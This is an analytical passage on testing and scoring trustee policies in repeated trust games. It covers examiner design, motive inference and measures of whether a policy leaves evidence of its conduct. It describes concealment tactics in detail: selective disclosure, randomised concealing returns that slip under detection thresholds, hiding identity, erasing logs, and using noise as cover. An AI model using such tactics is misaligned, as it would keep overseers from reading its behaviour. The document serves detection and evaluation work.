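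### Choosing the partners and the length

Each partner in the test set should create a situation that the others do not. For the running example, a small set could look like this.

| Investor | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Trigger investor | Ordinary play, with a penalty for poor returns |
| Always sends 10 | Whether the trustee returns money without that penalty |
| Always sends 10, with one return lost | Whether the trustee exploits forgiveness |
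| Sends 10 without seeing the multiplied amount | Whether the trustee returns less when it can hide the amount |
| Sends 2 for a few rounds, then 10 | Whether the trustee punishes low trust, and stops when trust recovers |
| Stops for two rounds, then sends 10 again | Whether the trustee accepts a fresh start |

The selective exploiter shows why the examiner should also combine these conditions. If the trustee's rule involves no chance, testing it against each of the six investors, once with a known length and once with a hidden length, takes only 12 games.

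Players who know how many rounds a game has can plan for the last one. Rossetti and Hilbe report that people in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas usually cooperate until three or four rounds before the end, unless the game is very short. In one online experiment with ten-round games, cooperation stayed high until round eight even after 20 days of practice. Axelrod avoided these end effects in his second tournament by not telling entrants how long the games would last.

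Testing only with the length hidden would be a mistake, because a last-round defector that does not know which round is the last returns half throughout and looks exactly like a fair returner. The examiner should run the policy with the length hidden and with it known, then compare the final three or four rounds. A large difference shows that the trustee's good conduct depended on having future rounds. Varying the known length also exposes a trustee programmed to defect in round ten, because it would defect in the middle of a 15-round game.

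### Noise and the number of runs

Random errors can reveal how a policy responds to situations that would never arise otherwise. As Rossetti and Hilbe explain, a mistake by one player can show whether a partner who has always cooperated would retaliate. But errors also change the course of play. A single accidental defection between two Tit for Tat players starts a cycle of retaliation, so a low cooperation rate may result more from bad luck and an unforgiving rule than from exploitation.

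Testing for a specific behavior takes fewer games if the examiner loses a payment on purpose than if payments are lost at random. The selective exploiter, for example, is exposed only if a payment disappears in one of the first nine rounds. If each payment has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, this happens in 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9 percent, of games with an investor who always sends. The examiner would then need 34 games for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A 5 percent chance of loss would reduce this to seven games, and a planned loss would reduce it to one. Random losses are still worth including because they can produce combinations that the examiner did not think of.

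Policies that involve chance need repeated runs even when accidents are planned. Suppose a trustee exploits a forgiving investor with probability *q* in each game. The chance that it never does so in *n* independent games is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At the 95 percent confidence level, thirty games without exploitation rule out only values of *q* above about 10 percent. Ruling out values above 1 percent takes about 300 such games.

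Those games must also be independent. Knight and colleagues found that the surviving code for Champion, the runner-up in Axelrod's second tournament, did not reset one of its counters, so what happened in one match could affect how it played the next. Champion dropped from second place to twelfth in their reconstruction when they corrected the error, but they could not tell whether it had affected the original result. An examiner should therefore restart a policy from the same initial state before each game, and run separate tests if the aim is to find out whether it remembers earlier partners.

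## Inferring strategies and motives from a record of play

An examiner who has only a record of past games cannot lose a payment on purpose or bring in a forgiving investor, but can look for a pattern, rule or motive that would account for the recorded moves. A method that assumes more about the player can support stronger conclusions from the same ten rounds, but those conclusions are no more reliable than the assumptions.

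### How returns respond to investments

A response measure shows how a trustee's returns change when the investor's behaviour changes. Early analyses of the ten-round game used such measures. According to Hula and colleagues, King-Casas and colleagues used regressions to relate changes in what one player sent to earlier investments and repayments. They called it "coaxing" when a trustee answered a small investment with much more than a fair split to win back the investor's trust.

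King-Casas and colleagues' data included 55 trustees with borderline personality disorder, a condition that often makes relationships hard to maintain, and 38 healthy trustees of similar background. Investors paired with the patients sent considerably less in the second half of the game. They proposed that this happened because the patients did not treat falling investments as a warning.

Suppose an investor in the running example alternates between sending 10 and 5, so the trustee receives 30 and 15 in turn. The last column gives the change in the returned share per extra unit invested.

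| Trustee | Returns out of 30 | Returns out of 15 | Mean returned share | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair returner | 15 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coaxing trustee | 12 | 9 | 0.5 | −0.04 |
| Matching trustee | 18 | 6 | 0.5 | +0.04 |

The response distinguishes these trustees where the mean returned share cannot, but it does not show which of them is prosocial. In *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015) distinguish coaxing that leads to cooperation from coaxing that leads to exploitation. In the pair described earlier, whose investor twice stopped sending after a poor return, the trustee repaid generously in round eight, received more investments, and kept everything in round ten.

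Measuring a response also requires investments that vary, which rules out games with the trigger investor.

Koshelev and colleagues used a more elaborate regression to sort 287 investors into groups. If *i* is the fraction invested in a round and *r* the fraction repaid, the simplest version with two rounds of memory is

*i*(*t*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*i*(*t* − 1) + *b*₂*r*(*t* − 1) + *b*₃*i*(*t* − 2) + *b*₄*r*(*t* − 2) + error

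The method estimates a separate set of coefficients for each group, together with the probability that each investor belongs to each group. The best-supported version had four groups and used the previous two rounds.

All the investors were healthy, while many of the trustees had a psychiatric diagnosis. Koshelev and colleagues wanted to detect the trustees' condition from the investors' reactions. One group of investors included 44 percent of those who had faced autistic adolescents, compared with 23 percent expected by chance. But investors who had faced healthy strangers were also overrepresented in this group, so an investor's membership in it is weak evidence about that investor's trustee.

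A similar regression could describe trustees, but it would also need to include the round number. Without it, the regression would predict the last-round defector's first nine moves accurately and treat the final defection as random error.

### Fitting small machines to whole games

Engle-Warnick and Slonim look for a complete rule instead of an average response. Each candidate rule is a finite automaton, a simple machine with a few internal states. The current state determines the player's move, and the partner's move determines the next state. A rule of always sending needs one state. A grim trigger needs two, one for sending and one for having stopped.

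They listed the distinct machines with up to three states, 176 for investors and 1,054 for trustees, and added some that punish or change their behaviour near the end. A machine fitted a game if it reproduced all the player's moves, given what the partner did. They then searched for small sets of machines that together fitted as many games as possible, and tested the chosen machines on held-out games.

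The table shows how many games at least one machine in each collection could reproduce.

| Candidate machines | Investors, known end | Trustees, known end | Investors, uncertain end | Trustees, uncertain end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 25% | 52% | 61% | 67% |
| Up to two states | 61% | 63% | 81% | 80% |
| Up to three states | 74% | 76% | 89% | 87% |
| One state, plus eight punishment and end-game machines | 91% | 96% | 80% | 86% |

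When players knew the game would last five rounds, a set of ten well-chosen machines did better than the full sets of 176 or 1,054 small ones. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the researcher thought of the right candidates. A large set can also fit by luck. A trustee who receives money in all five rounds can make only 32 sequences of moves, so a thousand machines will reproduce many of them whatever rule the trustee was following.

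Testing a strategy on games that were not used to choose it guards against mistaking a chance fit for a real one. In games with an uncertain end, the grim trigger strategy fitted investors almost as well in the new games as in those used to choose it. No single strategy fitted trustees as well. The best one fitted 57 percent of the games used to choose it and 46 percent of the new ones.

Even among the chosen machines, more than one could fit the same game. The leading investor machine fitted 40 percent of the games with a known end, but in half of these another chosen machine reproduced the same moves.

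### Grouping players who make mistakes

If the fit must be perfect, a trustee who follows a rule but slips once in ten rounds no longer fits it. Mixture estimation avoids this problem by assigning each type of player a probability for every move. It then finds each type's share of the population, and if necessary the move probabilities, that make the whole set of records most likely.

For example, suppose half of all trustees return money with probability 0.9 in each round and the other half with probability 0.3. A trustee returns money in the first three rounds but not in the fourth. The probability of this record is 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.073 for the first type and 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.019 for the second. By Bayes' rule, the trustee belongs to the more generous type with probability 0.073/(0.073 + 0.019), or about 79 percent. A longer record would make the answer more certain.

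Researchers have mostly used these methods on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and they disagree about the results. *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Heller and Tubul, 2023) analysed over 150,000 choices by 1,734 people in 12 earlier experiments. Heller and Tubul described each person by five cooperation rates: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They then used the k-means algorithm to sort people into groups that minimised the total squared distance between each person and their group's average.

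Heller and Tubul settled on five groups of players. About 30 percent of the players almost always defected and 5 percent almost always cooperated. Another 25 percent played roughly like Tit for Tat, 20 percent like a version of it that starts by defecting, and 20 percent like the grim trigger. Each group deviated somewhat from the pure strategy it resembled, and they found that these deviations mattered for predicting play.

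*Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Backhaus and Breitmoser, 2024) applied mixture estimation to data from the same 12 experiments and found only three types of player. Defectors nearly always defect. The other two types differ in how readily they cooperate in the first round, but both then follow a "semi-grim" strategy, in which they usually cooperate after mutual cooperation, usually defect after mutual defection, and choose at random if only one player defected. Even with cooperation probabilities fixed in advance at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3 for these three cases, the model fitted at least as well as any of 1,046 combinations of pure strategies.

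They also gave a reason to distrust the number of groups that k-means finds. In their simulations, 100 people each tossed a fair coin four times, and k-means grouped them by their share of heads. It always found at least three groups. When it found exactly three, their averages were near 15, 50 and 85 percent heads. About five people in 16 get at most one head by luck, and k-means doesn't account for how few tosses each person's rate is based on. The mixture model did account for the number of tosses, and it correctly found one kind of coin.

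Heller and Tubul report better predictions than the earlier analyses on both sides, so the simulation does not settle the matter. The practical disagreement is also smaller than it seems because, as Backhaus and Breitmoser point out, all of Heller and Tubul's groups except the defectors are closer to semi-grim than to any pure strategy.

The two accounts differ in what a player does after a single defection. A semi-grim player who forgives with probability 0.3 will fail to forgive four times in a row in 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, of cases. In those cases, the four observations are the same as they would be for a player who never forgives.

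If the only candidates in a mixture estimation are Tit for Tat and always defecting, the method will assign everyone to one of the two, even if nobody plays either. And a player it labels a defector in one game may cooperate in another. Heller and Tubul found that 65 percent of players followed the two most cooperative strategies in the games where cooperation was easiest to sustain, while 90 percent followed the two least cooperative strategies in the games where it was hardest.

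### Motives as weights on payoffs

Motive models try to explain behaviour across games by estimating what the player wants. The most common starting point is a utility function that the economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999. If the trustee earns *x* in a round and the investor earns *y*, then

trustee's utility = *x* − *a* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *g* × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

The weight *a* measures envy, the dislike of earning less than the other player, and *g* measures guilt, here the dislike of earning more. Only one of the two terms can apply in any round. *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought* (Xiang, Ray and colleagues, 2012) drops the envy term because it had little influence on play in the trust game.

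Suppose the investor sends 10 and the trustee returns *r*, up to half of the 30. The trustee then earns 30 − *r* and the investor earns *r*, so that

utility = (30 − *r*) − *g*(30 − 2*r*) = 30(1 − *g*) + (2*g* − 1)*r*

If *g* is below 0.5, utility falls with every unit returned. A trustee with a *g* of 0.4 gets a utility of 18 from keeping everything and 15 from returning half, so it keeps everything. If *g* is above 0.5, utility rises until the trustee has returned half, then falls because returning more gives up money without reducing guilt. In a single round, the model therefore predicts that a trustee will return either nothing or half.

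The same preference leads the trustee to return a smaller share after a small investment. If the investor sends 5 and keeps 5, the trustee receives 15, and a return of 5 leaves both with 10. A trustee with strong guilt therefore returns half of 30 but only a third of 15. Its response measure is +0.03, close to that of the matching trustee in the earlier table. Someone reading only that measure might think the trustee was punishing low trust, when it was equalising payoffs.

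Real players are less consistent than this, so the models add noise. The usual rule, called softmax, makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e raised to the power β × utility. A larger β means more consistent choices. A trustee with *g* = 0.4 and β = 1/3, choosing between keeping everything and returning half, would return half 27 percent of the time.

### Depth of reasoning and planning

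A selfish trustee may imitate a fair one while it can still earn money in later rounds, so a model of repeated play has to include what players expect from each other. Xiang and colleagues modeled these expectations with levels of reasoning. A level 0 player learns about its partner's guilt but treats the partner as naive. A level 1 player assumes that its partner reasons at level 0 and works out how such a partner would act. A level 2 player assumes that its partner reasons at level 1 and does the same. Each player bases its choice on the sum of the current round's utility and the next round's expected utility.

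The players in the model learn by Bayes' rule. Suppose an investor thinks that guilt weights of 0, 0.4 and 1 are equally likely, and that the trustee considers only the current round and chooses between keeping everything and returning half. With β = 1/3, the three types return half with probabilities of 0.007, 0.27 and 0.99. Seeing the trustee return half once therefore raises the investor's probability for the highest weight from 33 to 78 percent. An investor who realises that the trustee may be planning ahead should raise it by less.

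Researchers estimate each player's actual guilt and level by maximum likelihood, finding the parameter values that make the player's ten recorded choices most probable.

Xiang and colleagues fitted the model to 195 pairs and classified 102 investors as level 0, 49 as level 1 and 44 as level 2. Investors at levels 1 and 2 sent more from the start and earned more, and those at level 2 reduced their investments near the end. On average, the model gave an investor's choices a probability of about 30 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing among the five options.

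The investors' estimated levels may not be stable traits. Investors who played trustees with borderline personality disorder had lower levels than students who played healthy strangers, but so did investors who played healthy trustees of similar social background to the patients. The investors in both of these groups also came from that background, so their lower levels could come from the trustees' play, from differences between the investors, or from both.

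Working out what each player believes about the other takes more computation the further ahead the players look, and Xiang and colleagues looked only as far as the next round. Hula, Montague and Dayan made longer horizons practical by simulating a sample of possible continuations instead of calculating them all. Players in their model could plan zero, two or seven rounds ahead. They used guilt to explain why some trustees still split the money evenly in round ten, but did not claim it was the only explanation.

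The 2018 model by Hula and colleagues added risk aversion and irritation. A risk-averse investor values money kept more highly than money that may come back. Irritation builds up when a partner behaves worse than expected, and an irritated player stops planning and stops caring about fairness until the partner makes amends. The percentages below, converted from the published fits to 93 pairs, are the average probability that each version assigned to the players' choices.

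| Model | Investors | Trustees |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt, reasoning and planning | 27% | 32% |
| With risk aversion | 38% | 39% |
| With irritation as well | 43% | 47% |

Games simulated from the full model also resembled the real ones more closely. But the full model fits seven parameters to ten choices, so some improvement is inevitable. Hula and colleagues allowed for this with a small-sample version of the Bayesian information criterion, which penalised each parameter by about 0.46 points. The standard penalty for ten choices is about 2.3 points, which would make the simplest of the three models score best for trustees. The estimates for individual trustees therefore need cautious interpretation.

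Under the full model, a trustee's conduct may not reveal the motive behind it. A trustee with no guilt may exploit an investor deliberately, while one who does not foresee the investor's irritation may do so by accident. Sixty percent of the trustees with borderline personality disorder fit one or both of these descriptions, compared with 29 percent of the healthy trustees.

### The hidden-multiplier trust game

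Guilt in the Fehr-Schmidt function is a dislike of being ahead. Many economists instead use the word for a dislike of disappointing another person's expectations. We can call the first inequity aversion and the second guilt aversion. In an ordinary trust game, the two usually predict the same return, since investors tend to expect about half.

Van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019), in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, separated trustees' motives by giving the trustee information that the investor lacks. The investor believes that the experimenter always multiplies the investment by four, but the multiplier is two in a quarter of the rounds and six in another quarter. The trustee knows the true multiplier and knows that the investor does not. Each round is with a different anonymous investor, so the trustee has no reputation to protect.

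If the investor sends 10 and expects half of 40, the possible motives predict these returns.

| Motive | Trustee receives 20 | Trustee receives 40 | Trustee receives 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Guilt aversion | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Moral opportunism | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Greed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each round, a moral opportunist follows whichever of the two moral rules costs less. In ordinary rounds, shown in the middle column, only the greedy trustee can be told apart from the others.

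To capture all four motives in one formula, van Baar and colleagues used

utility = θ × share kept − (1 − θ) × min(guilt + φ, inequity − φ)

Here, guilt is the squared shortfall from what the investor expects, as a fraction of what the investor thinks the trustee has. Inequity is the squared difference between the trustee's share of all the money and one half. The weight θ measures greed. When φ is 0, only the smaller of guilt and inequity counts, which makes opportunism possible. A negative φ pushes the trustee towards guilt aversion, and a positive φ pushes them towards inequity aversion.

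Suppose a trustee with φ = 0 receives 60 and returns 20, exactly what the investor expected. Guilt is then zero, and inequity is (40/60 − 1/2)², or about 0.028. The formula counts only the smaller of these two costs, so the trustee keeps 40 with no moral penalty.

Of the 57 trustees, the model classified 24 as inequity-averse, 21 as opportunists, 7 as greedy and 5 as guilt-averse. When van Baar and colleagues fitted the model to four fifths of a trustee's choices and used it to predict the rest, it explained 86 percent of the variance on average. The model fitted better than inequity aversion alone, even after a penalty for its extra parameter, but this was the closest of the comparisons (p = 0.021).

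They also found that trustees with similar parameters had more similar patterns of brain activity in the ordinary rounds, where three of the motives predict the same return. This suggests that the classification reflects a real difference in how trustees decided how much to return.

The shares were fairly stable in later samples. In *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population*, van Baar, Klaassen and colleagues (2020) compared the original results with two new studies. In one, 102 participants played with the original multipliers and with a higher set. The other reversed the design by keeping the true multiplier at four and varying the investor's belief about it.

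In all three studies, inequity aversion and opportunism were the most common motives. The distribution of motives differed significantly between the two new studies (p = 0.038), apparently because guilt aversion became more common relative to greed when the design drew attention to expectations. That specific shift was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the reversed study did not differ significantly from the original one (p = 0.088).

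Individuals were also fairly consistent. In the study with two sets of multipliers, 74 participants stayed in the same category, and estimates from the two sets had a correlation of 0.95 for θ and 0.66 for φ. But participants played both sets in a single session, and the samples came from a Dutch student population. The results therefore support the claim that the share of people in each category recurs in that population more strongly than the claim that a person's motive lasts for years.

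### Telling motives apart

Parameter recovery is a basic check on any of these models. The researcher simulates players with known parameters, fits the model to their choices and compares the estimates with the true values. In van Baar, Chang and Sanfey's test, estimated and true values correlated at 1.00 for θ and 0.93 for φ. Hula and colleagues describe the parameters of their 2018 model as "broadly identifiable" from simulated games. Backhaus and Breitmoser report that their mixture method reliably recovered the kinds of strategy in simulated data.

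Parameter recovery shows that the data can distinguish one set of parameters from another if the model is right. The simulated players have only the motives the researcher gave them, so recovery can't show that the model is right.

Guilt aversion shows why motives are hard to infer from play. Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2025) compared it with reciprocity in *Disclosure of belief–dependent preferences in a trust game*. A guilt-averse trustee shares more readily if he thinks the investor expected him to share, while a reciprocating trustee shares less readily, because trusting someone without expecting much back is kinder. The researchers asked trustees how much of four euros they would pay back for each level of investor expectation from 0 to 100 percent, and used the pattern of answers to estimate both motives.

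Attanasi and colleagues found guilt aversion to be the most common motive, whereas it was the rarest in van Baar, Chang and Sanfey's sample. The studies differed in their games and in the motives they included. Attanasi and colleagues' model has no term for inequity aversion, and van Baar and colleagues' has none for reciprocity. Researchers can find only the motives they include in their model, so we should not read either result as the true share of guilt-averse people.

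Noise causes a similar problem within a single model. In the running example, a trustee with *g* = 0.4 and β = 1/3 and a completely selfish one with β = 1/15 choose among returns from 0 to 15 with the same relative frequencies. More rounds of the same kind will not separate them unless they sometimes return more than half, but rounds with small investments will. If the investor sends 2, the trustee receives 6 while the investor still has 8, so guilt does not affect the trustee's choices, and they show only how noisy it is.

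Even then, the meaning of β is uncertain. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* (Moutoussis, Trujillo-Barreto and colleagues, 2014) points out that a single noise parameter can combine mistakes, deliberate exploration and, in practice, the speed of learning.

To separate two explanations, a design has to vary something to which they predict different responses.

| Explanations to separate | What has to vary |
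|---|---|
| Inequity aversion and guilt aversion | The amount available, while the investor's expectation stays fixed, or the reverse |
| Guilt aversion and reciprocity | What the trustee thinks the investor expected |
| Concern for the investor and self-interest | Whether the trustee could still lose later investments |
| Inequity aversion and punishment of low trust | Whether the investor or a computer chose the small investment |
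| Weak guilt and noisy choices | The size of the investment |

Ten rounds with the trigger investor contain almost none of this variation. The multiplier is fixed, the amounts are visible, and the investment stays at 10 as long as the trustee repays it. Only round ten removes the trustee's reason to protect future investments, so the guilt model can identify the last-round defector. But it must give the fair returner, the selective exploiter and the concealer the same guilt weight, because their records are identical.

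## Scoring whether a policy leaves evidence of its conduct

A policy that returns a fair share and one that conceals its conduct can leave identical records, either because the game gave them no occasion to act differently or because the second policy hid the difference. Hiding it is a kind of conduct, so a scorer should try to measure it.

In the working definition used for this scorer, a policy is evidence-preserving if a partner or later examiner can work out from the record how it behaved, as far as the game allows. In practice, this means the trustee discloses what it did when it can. It does not use noise to hide its choices, for example by keeping the money in a game where payments sometimes go astray and letting the investor blame an accident. It also does not erase the record or avoid creating one, for example by playing under a new name.

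Being open is different from being generous.

| | Open | Concealing |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | Fair returner that shows how much it received | Fair returner that erases its log |
| Exploitative | Taker, whose empty returns everyone can see | Concealer |

A taker cheats its first investor but does nothing to hide it, so anyone who reads the record can avoid the taker. A score for evidence preservation should therefore rate the taker highly. A designer who finds that result absurd probably wants the score to measure generosity as well.

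### An amount that only the trustee sees

In the running example the money always triples, so the investor can calculate what share the trustee returned. Suppose instead that the investor sends 10, which is equally likely to become 20 or 60, and only the trustee sees which. Van Baar and colleagues hid the multiplier in a similar way to tell motives apart, but here the question is what the investor can infer.

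The fair returner gives back half of the amount it has, either 10 out of 20 or 30 out of 60. The concealer gives back 10 every time, which is half of 20 but a sixth of 60.

fair returner keeps on average (10 + 30)/2 = 20

concealer keeps on average (10 + 50)/2 = 30

The investor gets back an average of 20 from the fair returner and 10 from the concealer, which is no more than it sent. The trigger investor keeps sending to both because neither ever returns less than 10. Over ten rounds, the concealer makes 300 on average and leaves the investor with 100, while the fair returner and its investor average 200 each.

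A single return of 10 proves nothing, but a run of them is suspicious. A fair returner produces *n* returns of 10 in a row with probability (1/2)ⁿ, and the concealer does so with certainty. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record is under one policy than under the other, is therefore

1 / (1/2)ⁿ = 2ⁿ

After five returns of 10, the likelihood ratio is 32. If one trustee in ten is a concealer and the rest are fair, the odds of facing a concealer rise from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of about 78 percent. A single return of 30 rules out this policy.

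A more careful concealer would send back 30 in half of the rounds in which it has 60. It still keeps 25 on average, and no single return reveals the concealment. An examiner who flags every trustee with two or fewer returns of 30 in ten rounds would catch the careful concealer only 53 percent of the time, and would wrongly flag the roughly 5 percent of fair returners who were unlucky with the multiplier.

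### When silence becomes evidence

Suppose the trustee can show the investor, for free, how much it received. A fair returner that received 60 and sent back 30 doesn't need to, since a return above 20 already proves that the amount was 60. But a fair returner that received 20 and sent back 10 looks the same as a trustee that received 60 and kept 50, unless it shows the amount. Once all fair returners that received 20 do so, any trustee that returns 10 without showing the amount must have received 60.

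Economists call this process unravelling. *Voluntary versus mandatory information disclosure in the sequential prisoner's dilemma* (Kirchsteiger, Lenaerts and Suchon, 2024) traces the argument to Milgrom (1981). If unravelling occurs, voluntary disclosure works as well as mandatory disclosure, because everyone treats silence as an admission of bad conduct.

How much a silence reveals depends on how reliably honest trustees speak up. Let *d* be the probability that a fair returner with 20 successfully shows the amount. Suppose that the concealer shows its 20s just as often, since they make it look good, and never shows its 60s. A silent return of 10 then has probability ½(1 − *d*) from the fair returner and ½(1 − *d*) + ½ from the concealer, so the likelihood ratio is

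(2 − *d*) / (1 − *d*)

| Chance that a fair returner shows a 20 | Likelihood ratio after one silent return of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 11 |
| 1 | No limit |

With no disclosure, the ratio is still 2. A return of 10 with a visible 20 beside it is equally likely from both trustees, so it doesn't help tell them apart. An examiner who counts only what a trustee has shown will be misled by one that shows only its good rounds.

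*d* falls when something keeps fair trustees quiet, such as a fee for disclosing, a message that sometimes gets lost, or not realising how silence looks. The investor also has to be suspicious enough of silence. Kirchsteiger and colleagues review experiments in which a sender privately sees a random number and may show it to a receiver, who has to guess it. The sender earns more if the guess is high. Senders often withhold middling numbers, and receivers do not lower their guesses as much as they should when the sender stays silent. Film studios seem to profit from the same mistake by moviegoers when they release a film without showing it to reviewers first.

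### Who discloses when nobody has to

In *Voluntary Disclosure of Information and Cooperation in Simultaneous-Move Economic Interactions*, Kamei let people choose whether to reveal their past conduct. In each of 20 periods, two players received 20 units each and decided at the same time how much to put into a joint account. Each unit in the account paid 0.8 units to each player, so contributing one unit cost the giver 0.2 and gave the partner 0.8. From the second period on, players could show their new partner what they had contributed in the previous period. Disclosure was free in some sessions and cost one unit in others. Kamei matched players either at random or so that disclosers met other disclosers.

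| | Disclosure rate | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure possible | | 3.9 |
| Random partners, fee | 23% | 5.9 |
| Random partners, free | 54% | 7.5 |
| Sorted partners, free | 71% | 7.8 |
| Sorted partners, fee | 53% | 9.2 |
| Disclosure compulsory | | 11.5 |

Among random partners with free disclosure, players who had just contributed at least 17 units disclosed 94.5 percent of the time, and those who had contributed nothing did so 12.8 percent of the time. When disclosure carried a fee, the rates were 69.5 and 2.8 percent. If fair trustees in the hidden-amount game disclosed as often as these large contributors, a single return of 10 without disclosure would favour the trustee being a concealer rather than fair by about 19 to 1 when disclosure was free, but only about 4 to 1 when it carried a fee.

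Unravelling was far from complete. With random partners, disclosers contributed more than non-disclosers but earned less, because non-disclosers took advantage of them. This earnings gap was significant when disclosure was free, and sorting reversed it. The comparison with compulsory disclosure is less certain, since only 24 people played that version and they met partners from a fixed group of six.

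Kirchsteiger and colleagues found voluntary disclosure much more effective in a game closer to the trust game (*Does voluntary information disclosure lead to less cooperation than mandatory disclosure?*, discussion paper, 2022). The first mover could stay out, or enter and either cooperate or defect. If the first mover entered, the second mover then cooperated or defected. Each player got 5 if the first mover stayed out, 10 if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 20 and the other player got 1. The 386 participants played 30 periods with changing partners. A second mover's record listed how often that player had cooperated after the first mover cooperated and how often after the first mover defected.

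| Record shown to first movers | Both cooperate | Second mover cooperates after cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 36% |
| Compulsory | 26.4% | 53% |
| Voluntary | 23.6% | 53% |
| Compulsory, 10% of records lost | 15.7% | 37% |
| Voluntary, 10% of records lost | 21.3% | 47% |

Second movers with better records disclosed more often, and first movers correctly treated a missing record as a bad sign. In the voluntary versions, first movers cooperated 46 percent of the time when they saw a record and 19 percent when they did not. When disclosure was compulsory, so that a missing record could only have been lost by chance, the difference was 10 percentage points. First movers were suspicious of missing records from the first periods. When no records were lost, second movers who hid theirs returned cooperation only 35 percent of the time. Cooperating with them therefore earned a first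 mover 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 1 = 4.15 on average, less than the 5 from staying out.

Kirchsteiger and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Kamei's because the records differ in how easy they are to interpret. When both players move at once, a low contribution may be selfish or may be a response to a selfish partner. A second mover who defects on someone who has just cooperated can't be responding to selfishness, and neither can a trustee who defects. The result for voluntary disclosure is therefore more likely than Kamei's to carry over to trustees.

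### When the chance to disclose lowers trust

Lunawat (2013), in *An Experimental Investigation of Reputation Effects of Disclosure in an Investment/Trust Game*, ran the experiment closest to the hidden-amount example. In each of three periods, an investor with 10 units could send any part of them to a manager. The multiplier was equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and only the manager was sure to see it. In one version, the manager could choose at the start of each period to let the investor see it too. She had to commit before learning the multiplier, so she could not disclose only in the periods that made her look good.

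If managers cannot disclose the multiplier, the theory predicts that a selfish manager building a reputation behaves like the concealer. She returns half of what the investor sent, as though the multiplier had been 1. If the investor sends 8 and the multiplier is 4, she receives 32 and returns 4, where a fair manager would return 16. If managers can disclose the multiplier, a selfish manager must do so and return half of what she received to pass for a fair one, so investors should send more in total.

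Investors sent less when managers had the option to disclose, even though managers disclosed in about 81 percent of first periods. Investments averaged 4.8, 4.9 and 4.1 over the three periods with the option, compared with 6.6, 6.3 and 5.6 without it. The returned share was also lower with the option, at 0.16 against 0.30 in the last period. Lunawat attributes the lower investment to investors' initial beliefs, and infers from the return rates that investors gave a manager a 30 percent chance of being trustworthy with the option and 39 percent without it. But the two return rates use different standards. With the option, a return counted as good if it was about half of what the manager received. Without it, half of what the investor had sent was enough, and this easier test would raise the estimate even if beliefs were the same.

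In a follow-up, Lunawat first sorted managers with a one-round trust game, then told everyone that one manager in four had returned money. This time, investors sent more with the option to disclose (7.5, 7.7 and 7.4) than without it (4.4, 5.2 and 3.8), as the theory predicts. But each version had only one session of eight players, so a few unusually trusting investors could have produced the gap. It is safest to conclude that an option to disclose does not reliably raise trust, and that a scorer should not use investors' willingness to send as a substitute for measuring disclosure.

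### Playing without a name

A player can also prevent a record from forming. In Kamei's *Endogenous Reputation Formation under the Shadow of the Future*, groups of four played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with random partners, and each period had a 95 percent chance of being followed by another. Before each period, players could hide their identity number. If a player did, the partner knew only that they were facing someone from the group, and the hidden player's choice in that period never entered any record.

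When hiding was free and only the partners who had experienced a player's history could see it, people hid 39.5 percent of the time, and cooperation was 32 percentage points lower than in a version where nobody could hide. When the whole group could see each history, people hid 30 percent of the time and cooperation was 19 points lower. Players who hid were more likely to defect.

When Kamei charged 2 points for hiding, less than the 5 points a player gained by defecting on a cooperator, the hiding rate fell to about 3 percent in both versions. Cooperation did not differ significantly from its level when hiding was impossible. Each version had only two sessions, but the drop in hiding was very large. Hiding also became less common with experience. When the whole group could see histories and hiding was free, the hiding rate had dropped to a little over 10 percent by the last two of the five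 games. Some of the early hiding may therefore have come from players who had not yet seen how it would hurt them.

### Noise as cover

In *Moral Hazard and Reciprocity*, Castillo and Leo (2010) had players play a trust game with random partners for 20 rounds. The investor could keep $0.50 or send it to the trustee, in which case it tripled. The trustee could then keep the $1.50 or return $1.00. In a modified version, the trustee had a 20 percent chance in each round of having to keep the money. Only the trustee knew when this happened, which gave selfish trustees an excuse for returning nothing.

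When one trustee in five cannot return money, a trustee who cares only about how the money ends up should behave as in the standard game if free to choose. One who rewards trust should return money more often, because the investor is taking a bigger risk. Castillo and Leo report that trustees did not return money more often and, if anything, became more selfish. Investors sent significantly less, but the added risk could explain this even if they were no more suspicious of trustees. In the standard game, sending pays if at least 50 percent of trustees return the money. When one in five cannot, sending pays only if at least 62.5 percent of the others do.

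Moderate cheating is harder to detect amid noise than greedy cheating. Noise forces even a trustee who returns money whenever possible to keep it in 20 percent of rounds. Suppose another trustee also keeps it in a quarter of the rounds where the choice is free, which brings the total to 40 percent. Over ten rounds this cheat keeps the money four times on average, but an honest trustee has a 12 percent chance of keeping it at least that often, so a record this short can't settle whether a trustee cheated. Over 50 rounds the cheat averages 20, and an honest trustee has about a one in a thousand chance of reaching that number.

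In *Voluntary versus mandatory information disclosure*, when one record in ten was lost, second movers cooperated about 11 percentage points less often after the first mover had cooperated, although the estimate is only weakly significant (p = 0.063). Some second movers may have used the gap as cover, or a good record may have been worth less because it might not arrive. *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2020) gives more direct evidence that people use deniability as cover. In its repeated investment game, a reputation system reduced lies that investors could detect afterwards but had no effect on lies that remained deniable. A scorer that counts only provable misconduct would have recorded an improvement in honesty, although fraud persisted.

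### What a trustee says about itself

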